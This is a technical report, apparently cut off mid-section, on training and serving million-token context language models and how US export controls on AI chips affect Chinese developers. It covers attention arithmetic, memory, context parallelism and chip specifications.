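# Long-context language models and the US-China gap in AI computing power

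## Context windows, training clusters and AI chips

A language model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the leading models now accept about a million. Training such a model and running it for customers takes many fast chips with plenty of memory and fast links between them. Developers in the United States have more of this hardware than developers in China, partly because US rules restrict which chips companies may sell there. Can a developer with fewer and older chips train models that handle a million tokens as well as those of better-equipped rivals?

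Several Chinese developers already offer context windows of this size, but matching the performance of American models is harder. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced one such model in *Kimi K3* (2026) and conceded that it still trailed the strongest American models overall. Hugging Face, which hosts most openly released models, notes in its blog post *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that a large window is "just capacity, not performance". Even the richest developers have trouble using that capacity well. Google reports in *Long context*, a guide for programmers, that its Gemini models find a single planted fact in a long text almost every time but do worse when they have to find several.

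### How a model handles a long text

IBM's *What is a context window?* explains that the amount of text in a token varies widely, from a single character upwards. In English, a token is on average somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) equated 100,000 tokens with about 75,000 words. Google equates a million tokens with roughly eight novels or 50,000 lines of code.

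The context window has to hold the model's answer as well as the user's text. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text on which the developer trained the model. What the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, or weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. These normally don't include a company's private code base, so someone has to put the code in the window for the model to use it.

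Attention is how a language model relates each token to earlier ones. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it mixes in. This lets the model connect a surname on page 300 to a character who appeared on page 2. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models with million-token windows, describes this growth as the bottleneck for very long contexts.

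A model writes one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of work, so the system keeps them in memory, in what is called the KV cache. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes, and a long enough text can fill the chip's memory.

Most of the Chinese models in this comparison are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. M4, from the Chinese start-up MiniMax, has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). The design gets better performance out of limited computing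 power, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) links its popularity in China to the export controls on chips. It reduces arithmetic but not memory requirements, because the idle experts must stay readily accessible in case the next token uses them.

### Chips, memory and links

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers count the work of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and it is easy to confuse the two. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, note that many writers use the same abbreviation for both. For a developer with few chips the difference is important. The number of FLOP in a run depends on the model and the data, and a slow set of chips can get through the same number if its owner is willing to wait. (Waiting has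 a price too, when rivals bring out a new model every few months.)

A chip's rated speed is also only a ceiling. Before a chip can multiply numbers, it must fetch them from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with it. HBM limits how much data the chip can hold and how quickly it can read that data. Austin and colleagues warn that a chip can easily run at a tenth of its rated speed when moving parameters around in memory slows it down.

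The largest models do not fit on one chip, and training them on one would take far too long. Developers therefore use a training cluster, a set of linked chips that work on one training run. The links, called the interconnect, are faster within a server or rack than between them. The American chip maker Nvidia uses a technology called NVLink for the faster links. In practice, doubling the number of chips cuts training time by less than half, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Once the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, each additional chip speeds up training less and less.

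"Fewer and older chips" thus covers several different handicaps. A developer with fewer chips can partly compensate by taking more time. Chips with less HBM or slower links are harder to compensate for, since extra time does not make a model or a text fit in memory. A system can save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, or by moving data to the slower memory of the host computer, but both methods add computation or data traffic.

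### What a million tokens is for

The main commercial use of long context windows is agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. At each step, an agent runs a program or opens a file, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Every result goes into the context, and the model has to take it into account at every later step. MiniMax advertises M4 for engineering work that lasts hours, and Moonshot AI advertises Kimi K3 for long sessions in very large code bases.

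*WFDB-x* (2026) records how much text a model processed in ordinary use, and the cost, when the project's developers had AI agents rewrite a scientific software package in seven programming languages. The agents made 18,655 calls to the model, and each call reread the full context of its session, which averaged about 254,000 tokens. That average exceeds the 200,000 tokens that Anthropic gives as the standard window of its older models. Almost all of the reading came from a cache at a steep discount, but handling context still made up most of the bill. The text that the model wrote accounted for a little over a tenth.

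Long context windows also help with large document collections. A lawyer or analyst can give the model a whole file instead of guessing which pages matter. In a more unusual example, Google gave Gemini a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a dictionary and some 400 translated sentences. Gemini then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

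How much of this needs a million tokens is debatable. Developers used smaller windows for years, and their workarounds still work. One is retrieval, in which a search program finds the relevant passages and gives the model only those. Another is compaction, in which the system replaces the older part of a session with a summary. Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long sessions. Moonshot AI also used it in a web research test, starting at 300,000 tokens, although Kimi K3's window is more than three times that size. A summary loses detail, and nobody knows in advance which details the agent will need. But a developer that lacks the resources to run a million tokens can still use these methods, so comparing window sizes alone will overstate its disadvantage.

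Long context is of strategic interest mostly because of the same agents. A model that can work alone for hours can do research and engineering, including work on AI itself. Moonshot AI reports that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Kernels are the low-level routines that run on the chips. Faster kernels get more out of the same hardware, which is especially useful to a developer short of chips.

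Cyberattacks are another long task with many steps. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, reports that Kimi K3 got through fewer steps of a long attack scenario on average than the leading American models and completed it less often. The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the test compared maximum ability, not the products that customers get. The test also did not isolate long context from general hacking skill, but Kimi K3's million-token window was evidently not enough for it to match the American models.

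### Four stages at which hardware can bind

A chip shortage affects some stages of developing and running a model more than others. A developer may have enough chips to train a model on long texts but too few to train it by having it attempt long tasks, or enough for both but too few to serve the model to millions of people.

Pre-training gives a model most of its general knowledge by teaching it to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text. Developers begin with short sequences because attention requires less computation on them. DeepSeek-AI started its V4 models on sequences of a few thousand tokens and lengthened them in steps. At short lengths, training speed depends mainly on the number of chips in the cluster, their speed and how well they exchange results. A developer with a small cluster can build a smaller model, use fewer active parameters, train on less text or take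 longer.

Developers extend a model to long sequences late in training, and this stage has different requirements. The training system has to store intermediate results for the tokens of a sequence until it has calculated the parameter updates. For a very long sequence, these results do not fit in a single chip's HBM. Engineers then use context parallelism, which splits the sequence across several chips that exchange keys and values over the interconnect. A cluster with plenty of FLOP per second may still lack the memory or fast links for this. Developers also need long texts that are coherent throughout, and DeepSeek-AI made a particular effort to collect scientific papers and technical reports for this purpose.

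Reinforcement learning on long tasks teaches a model to use its context window. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Each round of learning takes many attempts, and each attempt can run to hundreds of steps. The model generates each attempt token by token, while its KV cache grows in memory. The developer also needs ordinary computers to run the agents' programs. Much of the hardware at this stage does the same job as in serving, so chips too weak for a large pre-training run may still be useful here.

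Serving users takes computing power for as long as a model is in use. All the users on a server can share one copy of the model's weights, but every active request needs its own KV cache, so longer contexts reduce the number of requests that fit on a chip, as Raschka explains. Prices reflect this, with OpenAI doubling the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra for requests above 272,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. MiniMax moves much of M4's cache out of HBM onto solid-state drives, which are slower but far easier to buy. Whoever runs a model with openly released weights has to provide the hardware, and Moonshot AI advises using a large group of tightly linked chips for Kimi K3.

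### The developers on each side

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Elon Musk's xAI and Meta also compete. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field. The three main developers mostly sell access to their best models without releasing the weights.

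Chinese developers are more numerous and more often release their weights, but their budgets differ greatly. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai work under tight limits on computing power and concentrate on a single flagship model, while a company like Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a whole family of models. Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei are also large technology companies. Alibaba and Tencent each released a flagship with a million-token window in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) and *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Comparing "China" with "the United States" therefore groups start-ups with some of the largest companies in Asia.

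Since October 2022, the US government has limited sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, these limits have made computing power scarce in China, while American companies are building ever larger clusters.

Chinese developers also use Chinese chips. In June 2026 Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, a model with a million-token context window. Meituan trained it on Chinese chips, and it was the largest model anyone in China had trained that way, according to *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026).

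## What a million-token sequence costs to train, and how many GPUs it needs

LongCat-2.0 is proof that a developer can train a model with a million-token window on Chinese chips. How many chips such training takes depends on both arithmetic and memory. Simple algebra gives a fair estimate of both, and research teams have recently measured them on anything from one GPU to 512. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

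### Counting the arithmetic

A model uses each of its parameters in one multiplication and one addition to process a token. With N parameters, it needs about 2N FLOP per token for the forward pass, in which it predicts the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the total is about 6N per token, or 6NT for a sequence of T tokens.

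Attention adds a second term. A model is a stack of L layers, and in each layer a token's query meets the key of every earlier token. Each comparison takes 2d FLOP, where d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Mixing in the earlier token's value takes another 2d. A sequence of T tokens contains about T²/2 pairs of a token and an earlier one, so attention costs 2LdT² in the forward pass and, with the backward pass, three times that:

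training cost of one sequence ≈ 6NT + 6LdT²

The calculations in the table are for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same dimensions as Meta's Llama 3 8B.

| Sequence length (tokens) | Parameter term (FLOP) | Attention term (FLOP) | Attention relative to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.13 |
| 61,000 | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
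| 128,000 | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ | 12.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.48 × 10¹⁷ | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 16 |

Attention adds 13% to the arithmetic of training on 8,000-token sequences, but at a million tokens it takes about 16 times as much arithmetic as everything else combined. Training on a million tokens as one sequence therefore takes about 15 times as much arithmetic as training on the same tokens in 125 sequences of 8,000.

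Measured times agree fairly well with the formula. Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Untied Ulysses*, timed training steps (updates of the parameters) of Llama 3 8B on eight H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022. A step on a single million-token sequence took 276 seconds, of which attention took 251, or 91%. The formula puts attention at 94% of the arithmetic.

Some papers use a factor of 12 instead of 6 in the attention term because they count every pair of tokens twice, as if a token could also attend to later ones. This can nearly double the reported speed. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 and reports that a single GPU ran at 407 trillion FLOP per second when training a 7-billion-parameter model on 512,000 tokens. With a factor of 6, the speed would be about 217 trillion. The step took 871 seconds whichever factor is used, so step times are safer to compare than FLOP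 rates.

Attention's share of the arithmetic also depends on the size of the model. In a typical dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, N is roughly 12Ld². The ratio of attention arithmetic to parameter arithmetic is then about T/(12d), so a model four times as wide has a ratio a quarter as large. Mixture-of-experts models have a higher ratio because N counts only their active parameters, while the attention arithmetic stays the same. A model with the layers and width of the example but only 3 billion active parameters would use as much arithmetic for attention as for parameters at 23,000 tokens instead of 61,000. Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts models because they save arithmetic, but the share saved is much smaller on long texts. This is probably one reason why these developers have put so much work into reducing the arithmetic that attention requires.

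### What has to fit in memory

Some of the memory used in training does not depend on the length of the text. Yuan and colleagues count at least 12 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient (the direction and size of the change that the backward pass calculates) and eight for two running averages kept by the training method. That makes 96 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model, already more than one H100 can hold, and 24,000 GB for a model with 2 trillion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model needs this memory for all its parameters, active or not.

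The number of stored keys and values grows with the length of the text. Attention runs as several parallel heads, each with its own queries, and groups of heads often share one set of keys and values to save space. *DeepSeek-V4* uses as its baseline a common arrangement with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. A model with 61 layers then stores 61 × 8 × 128 numbers for the keys of each token and as many for the values. At two bytes per number, that is about 250 KB per token, or 250 GB for a million tokens. The V4 models compress this cache to about 2% of that size.

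A system that serves users has to keep the whole cache. How much of it a training system has to keep at once depends on the method. If it processes the entire sequence one layer at a time, it needs only one layer's keys and values at once, about 4 GB in this example.

Training has a larger memory problem in the activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass leaves behind for the backward pass. Ghadia and colleagues give rules for estimating them. For a million tokens and a width of 4,096, the rules work out as follows:

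- The representation of the text that one layer passes to the next takes 8 GB.
- Attention in one layer takes about 66 GB at its peak, including buffers for sending data between chips. (This is somewhat high for Llama 3 8B, whose heads share keys and values.)
- The feed-forward network, the part of each layer that contains most of the parameters, takes about 102 GB.
- The last stage of the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for every position in the text. It takes almost 1,000 GB.

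Storing all intermediate results would multiply the attention and feed-forward memory by the number of layers. Ghadia and colleagues cite a 14-billion-parameter video model whose activations reached 8,000 GB at a million tokens.

Engineers can reduce this in several ways. The feed-forward network and the final scoring treat each token separately, so the system can process the text in small tiles without storing the full result. This removes the largest item on the list with almost no overhead.

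Recomputation reduces the memory that each layer adds. During the forward pass, the system saves only the input to each layer. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first. At each layer, the system reruns the forward computation from the saved input, uses the results to calculate the gradients, and discards them before moving on. In the example, it has to store 32 inputs of 8 GB each, or about 260 GB, plus the working memory of a single layer. Running the whole forward pass twice raises the amount of arithmetic by a third.

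On long sequences, most of that extra third goes to recomputing attention. In *NSP*, a ByteDance paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that recomputing attention takes far more computation than recomputing most other parts of a layer. It can be worthwhile to store the output of attention and recompute only the rest. When Ghadia and colleagues did this at 512,000 tokens, training ran 24% faster and used only half a gigabyte more memory.

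The system can also move the saved inputs to the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than HBM and usually much larger. This is called offloading. It works well for the inputs to each layer because the time each one will be needed is predictable long in advance, so the system can fetch it while the GPU is busy with something else.

### Ring attention and Ulysses

Context parallelism divides what is left among several chips. With eight chips and a million tokens, each chip holds 125,000 tokens. Outside attention, a model handles each token separately, so each chip can process its share without receiving anything from the others. But in attention, a token at the end of the sequence needs the keys and values of tokens on all eight chips. There are two main ways to bring these keys and values together.

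In ring attention, each chip keeps its own queries and passes keys and values around a ring of chips. While a chip compares its queries with its own keys, it sends its keys and values to the next chip and receives a block of them from the previous one. It then compares its queries with the new block while passing that block on. After seven transfers, every query has been compared with every block. The chip keeps a running total for each query, so it never has to hold all the keys and values at once. Tokens near the start of the text have few earlier tokens to attend to, so a chip that held only those would soon have nothing to do. In practice, each chip therefore gets one piece from the front of the sequence and one from the back.

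Ulysses, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2023, divides attention among chips by head. Before attention, the chips exchange queries, keys and values all at once, so that each chip has the entire sequence but only some of the heads. With 32 heads and eight chips, each chip gets four heads. Each head's attention is computed independently, so each chip can run ordinary attention over the full million tokens. A second exchange then returns the results to the chips that hold the corresponding tokens.

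Llama 3 8B has 32 heads for queries and 8 for keys and values. With these dimensions and eight chips, ring attention delivers about 3.6 GB to each chip per layer in the forward pass. Ulysses moves about 2.2 GB, even though it also sends queries and results, because each chip sends only its own share of the tokens. With more chips, the figure for Ulysses falls further, while each chip in a ring still has to receive almost all the keys and values. But Ulysses needs at least one head per chip, which limits it to 32 chips for this model, while ring attention does not have this limit. Many systems combine the two, using Ulysses inside a server, where the links are fast, and a ring between servers.

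Within one server, the choice between Ulysses and a ring makes little difference to speed at a million tokens. Ghadia and colleagues measured 475 tokens per second on each GPU with Ulysses and 459 with a ring. The data the chips exchange grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the length, so on the same chips the exchange takes a smaller share of the time as texts get longer. The exchange took under six seconds of a 276-second step at a million tokens.

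By then memory is the tighter limit, because Ulysses must store the queries, keys and values of all heads, along with the buffers used to transfer them. UPipe, proposed by Ghadia and colleagues, runs Ulysses on a few heads at a time and reuses the same memory for the next few. For a model with 64 heads on eight GPUs, this cuts that memory use by 87.5%. Speed stays about the same because, on a very long text, even one head is enough work to keep a GPU busy.

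Training also wastes computing time because real texts vary widely in length. Wang and colleagues found that 94% of the samples in three collections of training texts were shorter than 8,000 tokens and only 0.12% were longer than 128,000. In one typical batch, texts under 16,000 tokens supplied 62% of the tokens but only about 13% of the arithmetic. If a developer splits every text over many chips, the chips spend time on unnecessary data exchanges for the short ones. If it splits none, the chips with short texts have to wait for the few with long texts. ByteDance's system lets each GPU work in a large group for a long text and a small group for short ones within the same training step. On 64 GPUs, with texts of up to 384,000 tokens, it trained up to 1.48 times as fast as a system with one fixed group size. This kind of scheduling can considerably help a company with a limited number of chips.

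### A 2-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs

In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) ran an internal Nvidia mixture-of-experts model on 512 of the company's GB300 chips. The model has 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active, which makes it roughly the size of today's largest open models. The team lengthened the sequences from 8K to 1M tokens but kept the total at 4M tokens per step, so each step contained fewer sequences as they grew longer. (K and M are powers of two here, so 1M is 1,048,576.) The team also split the longer sequences over more GPUs.

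| Sequence length | Sequences per step | GPUs per sequence | Step time (seconds) | Trillion FLOP per second per GPU | Memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 512 | 1 | 5.1 | 1,258 | 272 |
| 64K | 64 | 8 | 7.0 | 1,127 | 280 |
| 256K | 16 | 32 | 12.4 | 1,018 | 290 |
| 1M | 4 | 128 | 35.8 | 883 | 283 |

The paper reports a 30% loss of throughput, measured as the rate of arithmetic on each GPU. For a developer with a fixed amount of text to train on, tokens per second matter more, and these fall sevenfold, from about 820,000 to 117,000 for the whole cluster. Most of the slowdown comes from the extra arithmetic given by the formula above. A step with 1M-token sequences requires about five times as much arithmetic as a step with 8K-token sequences, and the GPUs do that arithmetic 1.4 times more slowly.

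Part of the loss of speed came from standard attention, which grew from 3% of GPU activity to 64%. It ran in 16-bit numbers, whereas the rest of the model used 8-bit numbers, which the chips multiply faster. The links between chips also contributed. Up to 256K tokens, the GPUs that shared a sequence all sat in one group of 72 with fast NVLink connections. At 1M, each sequence occupied 64 GPUs in each of two such groups, and keys and values had to cross the slower network between them. The GPU did no arithmetic during 99.8% of the time this exchange took. Fan and colleagues kept the parameters off the slower network as far as they could. Each GPU stores a fraction of the parameters and collects the rest just before it needs them, and for the parts of the model outside the experts, it collects them from within the fast group.

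Memory per GPU hardly changed, because each GPU held 8K tokens at every length. The chips were already nearly full at 8K. The parameters, gradients and running averages of a 2-trillion-parameter model take at least 24,000 GB, which would fill about 80 GB300s or 300 H100s before they held any tokens. A developer that can pre-train such a model therefore has enough chips to hold a million-token sequence, if it can link them well enough. At the measured speed, the 512 GPUs would take about ten days to process 100 billion tokens in million-token sequences.

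This was a speed test with random parameters and with tokens artificially spread more evenly over the experts than in real training. The model also uses linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention, in some of its layers. With standard attention in every layer, the arithmetic would have grown by more than a factor of five.

### Long sequences on one to eight GPUs

Other groups have tried to train on long sequences with as few GPUs as possible. Ghadia and colleagues used UPipe to train Llama 3 8B on 5M-token sequences on a single server with eight H100s. The previous best method reached 4M tokens on the same hardware. They fit sequences this long largely by offloading the saved layer inputs to the server's ordinary memory. By the arithmetic above, those inputs take up about 1,400 GB at this length, and the server had about 2,000 GB. They also used UPipe to train a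 32-billion-parameter model on 4M-token sequences with 16 H100s.

MegaTrain keeps the parameters in ordinary memory too. The GPU receives one layer at a time and discards it after use, while the next layer is already being transferred. Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of 512K tokens with one GH200, an Nvidia product that connects a GPU to a CPU through an unusually fast link. With this method, the amount of ordinary memory limits the size of the model. The largest model they trained this way had 120 billion parameters, which take up 1,440 GB at 12 bytes each, on a machine with 1,500 GB.

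*Out of the Memory Barrier* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Xiamen University, describes a system that reads the text in chunks of a few thousand tokens, keeps only each chunk's keys and values, and discards the other activations. For the backward pass, it goes through the chunks in reverse order and recomputes the activations it needs, so activations take the same amount of memory however long the text is. The keys and values still take more memory as the text gets longer, so the system moves them to the computer's main memory and brings them back to the GPU layer by layer. GPU memory use grows by only about 10 MB for every 10,000 tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model can train on a 4-million-token sequence with a single H200. Li and colleagues note that an earlier project by Xu and others used 256 GPUs to extend a model to the same length.

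These methods save memory but require as much arithmetic as before, or more, so one GPU still cannot do the work of 256.

| Study | Model | Hardware | Sequence | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghadia and colleagues | 8 billion | 8 H100s | 1M | 276 seconds |
| Ghadia and colleagues | 8 billion | 8 H100s | 5M | nearly 2 hours |
| Yuan and colleagues | 7 billion | 1 GH200 | 512K | 871 seconds |
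| Li and colleagues, standard attention | 7 billion | 1 H200 | 256K | about 1,000 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, sparse attention | 7 billion | 4 H200s | 1M | 176 to 422 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | 2 trillion | 512 GB300s | 4 × 1M | 36 seconds |

Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds for a 256K-token training step with standard attention. If the time keeps growing roughly with the square of the length, a 4M-token step would take two to three days on their single GPU, and useful training takes hundreds of steps. For the longest texts they use sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones. This approximation is much faster, but they write that its effect on tasks that depend on the whole text needs further study.

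Ghadia and colleagues' eight H100s process about 3,800 tokens per second with million-token sequences. At that speed, 100 billion tokens would take ten months, even though the model has only 1/250th as many parameters as Nvidia's. That is fast enough for a university group that wants to adapt a small model with a few hundred million tokens, but too slow for a company that has to keep up with rivals.

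These studies also don't test whether the model learned to use long texts. *torchtune* (Obozov, Griot and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library from Meta's PyTorch team, reports training a Llama 3.2 model on samples of about a million tokens with ring attention on eight H100s. The run reached 6,720 tokens per second, and memory use peaked at 79.2 GB on each GPU during the final scoring of the vocabulary. But the researchers made the samples by joining short exercises from a public data set, so nothing at the end of a sample depends on the beginning. Li and colleagues came closer to real training by joining scientific papers together and reporting how well the model predicted the text, but they did not test it on long tasks.

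The small-hardware studies show that a shortage of HBM is less of an absolute barrier than it was a few years ago. A developer can replace much of the HBM with ordinary memory and clever scheduling, but training then takes longer. The delay is practical only if long sequences make up a small part of the training.

### Why the long stage is a small part of the bill

Training the example's 8-billion-parameter model on million-token sequences from start to finish would take 15 times as much arithmetic as training it on 8,000-token sequences. Nobody does this, because most of what a model has to learn, such as grammar, facts and the conventions of programming languages, fits into a few thousand tokens. DeepSeek-AI lengthened the sequences for V4 in stages, from 4K tokens to 16K, then 64K and finally 1M.

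However, developers can't skip the long stage altogether. A model encodes the position of each token, and it performs badly at positions that never occurred in its training. Some methods stretch the position codes without any training. According to research that Li and colleagues cite, these methods can make a model worse on short texts, or give it good scores on simple tests while it still fails on tasks that require understanding a long text. The same research suggests that fairly brief training on long sequences is enough to do better.

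DeepSeek-AI gave figures for this stage in its technical report on V3, the predecessor of the V4 models. Extending V3 from 4K to 128K tokens took 119,000 GPU-hours out of a total of about 2.79 million, or 4%. The extension covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion in the main stage. It took about five times as many GPU-hours per token as the main stage, but added little to the total because it used so few tokens.

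A million tokens is eight times V3's final length, and with standard attention the long stage would take a larger share of the training arithmetic. If the developer in the example trains on sequences of 8,000 tokens and switches to a million for the last 1% of the tokens, that 1% accounts for about 13% of all the arithmetic. At 5%, which Li and colleagues say may be enough for commercial quality, it would account for 45%. The share stays small only if the developer keeps the stage short or uses a form of attention that needs less arithmetic, and DeepSeek-AI switched to such a form for V4. In any case, a developer soon runs out of good material for a long stage, because so few natural texts are longer than 128,000 tokens.

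A developer with few chips therefore does most of its pre-training arithmetic in the short-sequence stage, where the length of the context window makes no difference. The long-sequence stage adds days or weeks, but during it the developer needs either a lot of memory close to each chip or fast links between more than a hundred chips.

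## What newer chips and larger clusters change

The chips in Nvidia's million-token test combine large memories with fast links. Chinese developers have mostly trained on chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules and, more recently, on Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend series.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | HBM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Fast link, one way (GB/s) | Chips sharing fast links |
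|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 450 | 8 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 200 | 8 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 450 | 8 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 450 | 8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 | 8.0 | 900 | 8 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 278 | 8.0 | 900 | 72 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | – | 128 | 3.2 | 270 to 400 | 384 |
| Ascend 950PR (announced) | – | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 1,000 | – |
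| Ascend 950DT (announced) | – | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 8,192 |

Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the figure above, because it includes the speedup from a shortcut for matrices in which half of the numbers are zero. It also adds together both directions of a link, which gives 900 GB/s instead of 450. The table leaves out the shortcut and counts one direction, as the research firm SemiAnalysis does in its pages *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, *NVIDIA B200* and *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

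DeepSeek-AI's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the H800 as similar to the H100 but with slower links. Blablová and Rahman (2025) compiled the 910C figures for Epoch AI in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They give its link speed as 540 GB/s in both directions combined, but Huawei's comparison with the 950 series implies about 800 GB/s. Huawei announced the 950 figures as targets in September 2025, and the DT version is due at the end of 2026.

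### What each property limits

Arithmetic speed limits pre-training, and it limits attention on long sequences even more. It also determines how quickly a model can process a long prompt before it starts generating output.

A chip's HBM capacity limits how much text it can hold. The 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section stores about 131 KB of keys and values per token, or 131 GB for a million tokens, and its parameters take up another 16 GB. Of the chips in the table, only the B200 and the GB300 could hold both.

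Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model generates text, because the chip has to read the parameters and the whole KV cache for every new token. With 128,000 tokens in the context, the example model and its cache take up 33 GB. An H100 can read that much about 100 times a second, so it can generate at most about 100 tokens a second for a single user. The limit is about 120 tokens a second for the H20, 240 for the B200 and just under 100 for the 910C.

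The speed of the links between chips limits how well they can split one model or one text between them. Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on link speed because every token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back in every layer.

### Why the H800 has slow links and the H20 slow arithmetic

The first US rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and link speed, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) explains. A chip could therefore keep all of its computing power if its links were slow enough. Nvidia cut the H100's two-way link speed from 900 to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the H800 from March 2023. It also reduced the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but hardly at all for language models.

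DeepSeek-AI trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training time of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so training on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 37 billion × 1 trillion = 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing this by 180,000 GPU-hours gives an actual speed of about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip.

In late 2023 the US government dropped the link test and tightened the limit on computing power, which ruled out the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has the full link speed and more memory than the H100, but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. An H20 running at its full rated 8-bit speed of 296 trillion FLOP per second would still be slower than DeepSeek's H800s were in practice. V3's pre-training took 54 days on the H800s and would have taken about a year on the same number of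 H20s running at the same fraction of their rated speed.

The H20 is much better at generating text, because generation depends mostly on memory. For the example model it is slightly faster than an H100. It loses this advantage with models such as DeepSeek-V3, which compress their cache and do much more arithmetic for each byte they read.

Huawei divides the work the same way in its 950 series. The PR version is for reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and uses slower, cheaper memory. The DT version is for generating text and for training, and has memory two and a half times as fast.

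### Memory bandwidth and the supply of HBM

Blablová and Rahman found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips grew by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with about 13% for non-Chinese chips. They wrote that if these rates continued, Chinese chips could catch up as soon as the next generation.

That looks optimistic. The B200 reads its memory 2.5 times as fast as the 910C, and at those growth rates it would take about ten years to close such a gap. The averages probably also include many less powerful chips. Among the leading chips in Blablová and Rahman's table, bandwidth grew by about 37% a year from Nvidia's V100 (2017) to the B200 (2024), and by about 20% a year from Huawei's 910A (2019) to the 910C (2024).

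Blablová and Rahman say the trend might not last because export controls now cover HBM. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of it. Huawei said it would use HBM of its own design in the 950 series. Even if Huawei meets its targets, the DT version will have half the memory bandwidth of a B200, a chip from 2024, and the PR version will have less than Huawei's 910C.

Memory is scarce for everyone, though not equally. Zhao and colleagues estimate that models' memory needs are growing by more than 1,000% a year and HBM capacity by less than 50%. Developers with unrestricted access to chips therefore also have to limit their memory use.

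### DeepSeek's balance rule for links

A chip does no useful work while it waits for data from other chips. But if it can do other arithmetic while the data travel, the transfer adds no time. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates how fast the links between chips must be for this.

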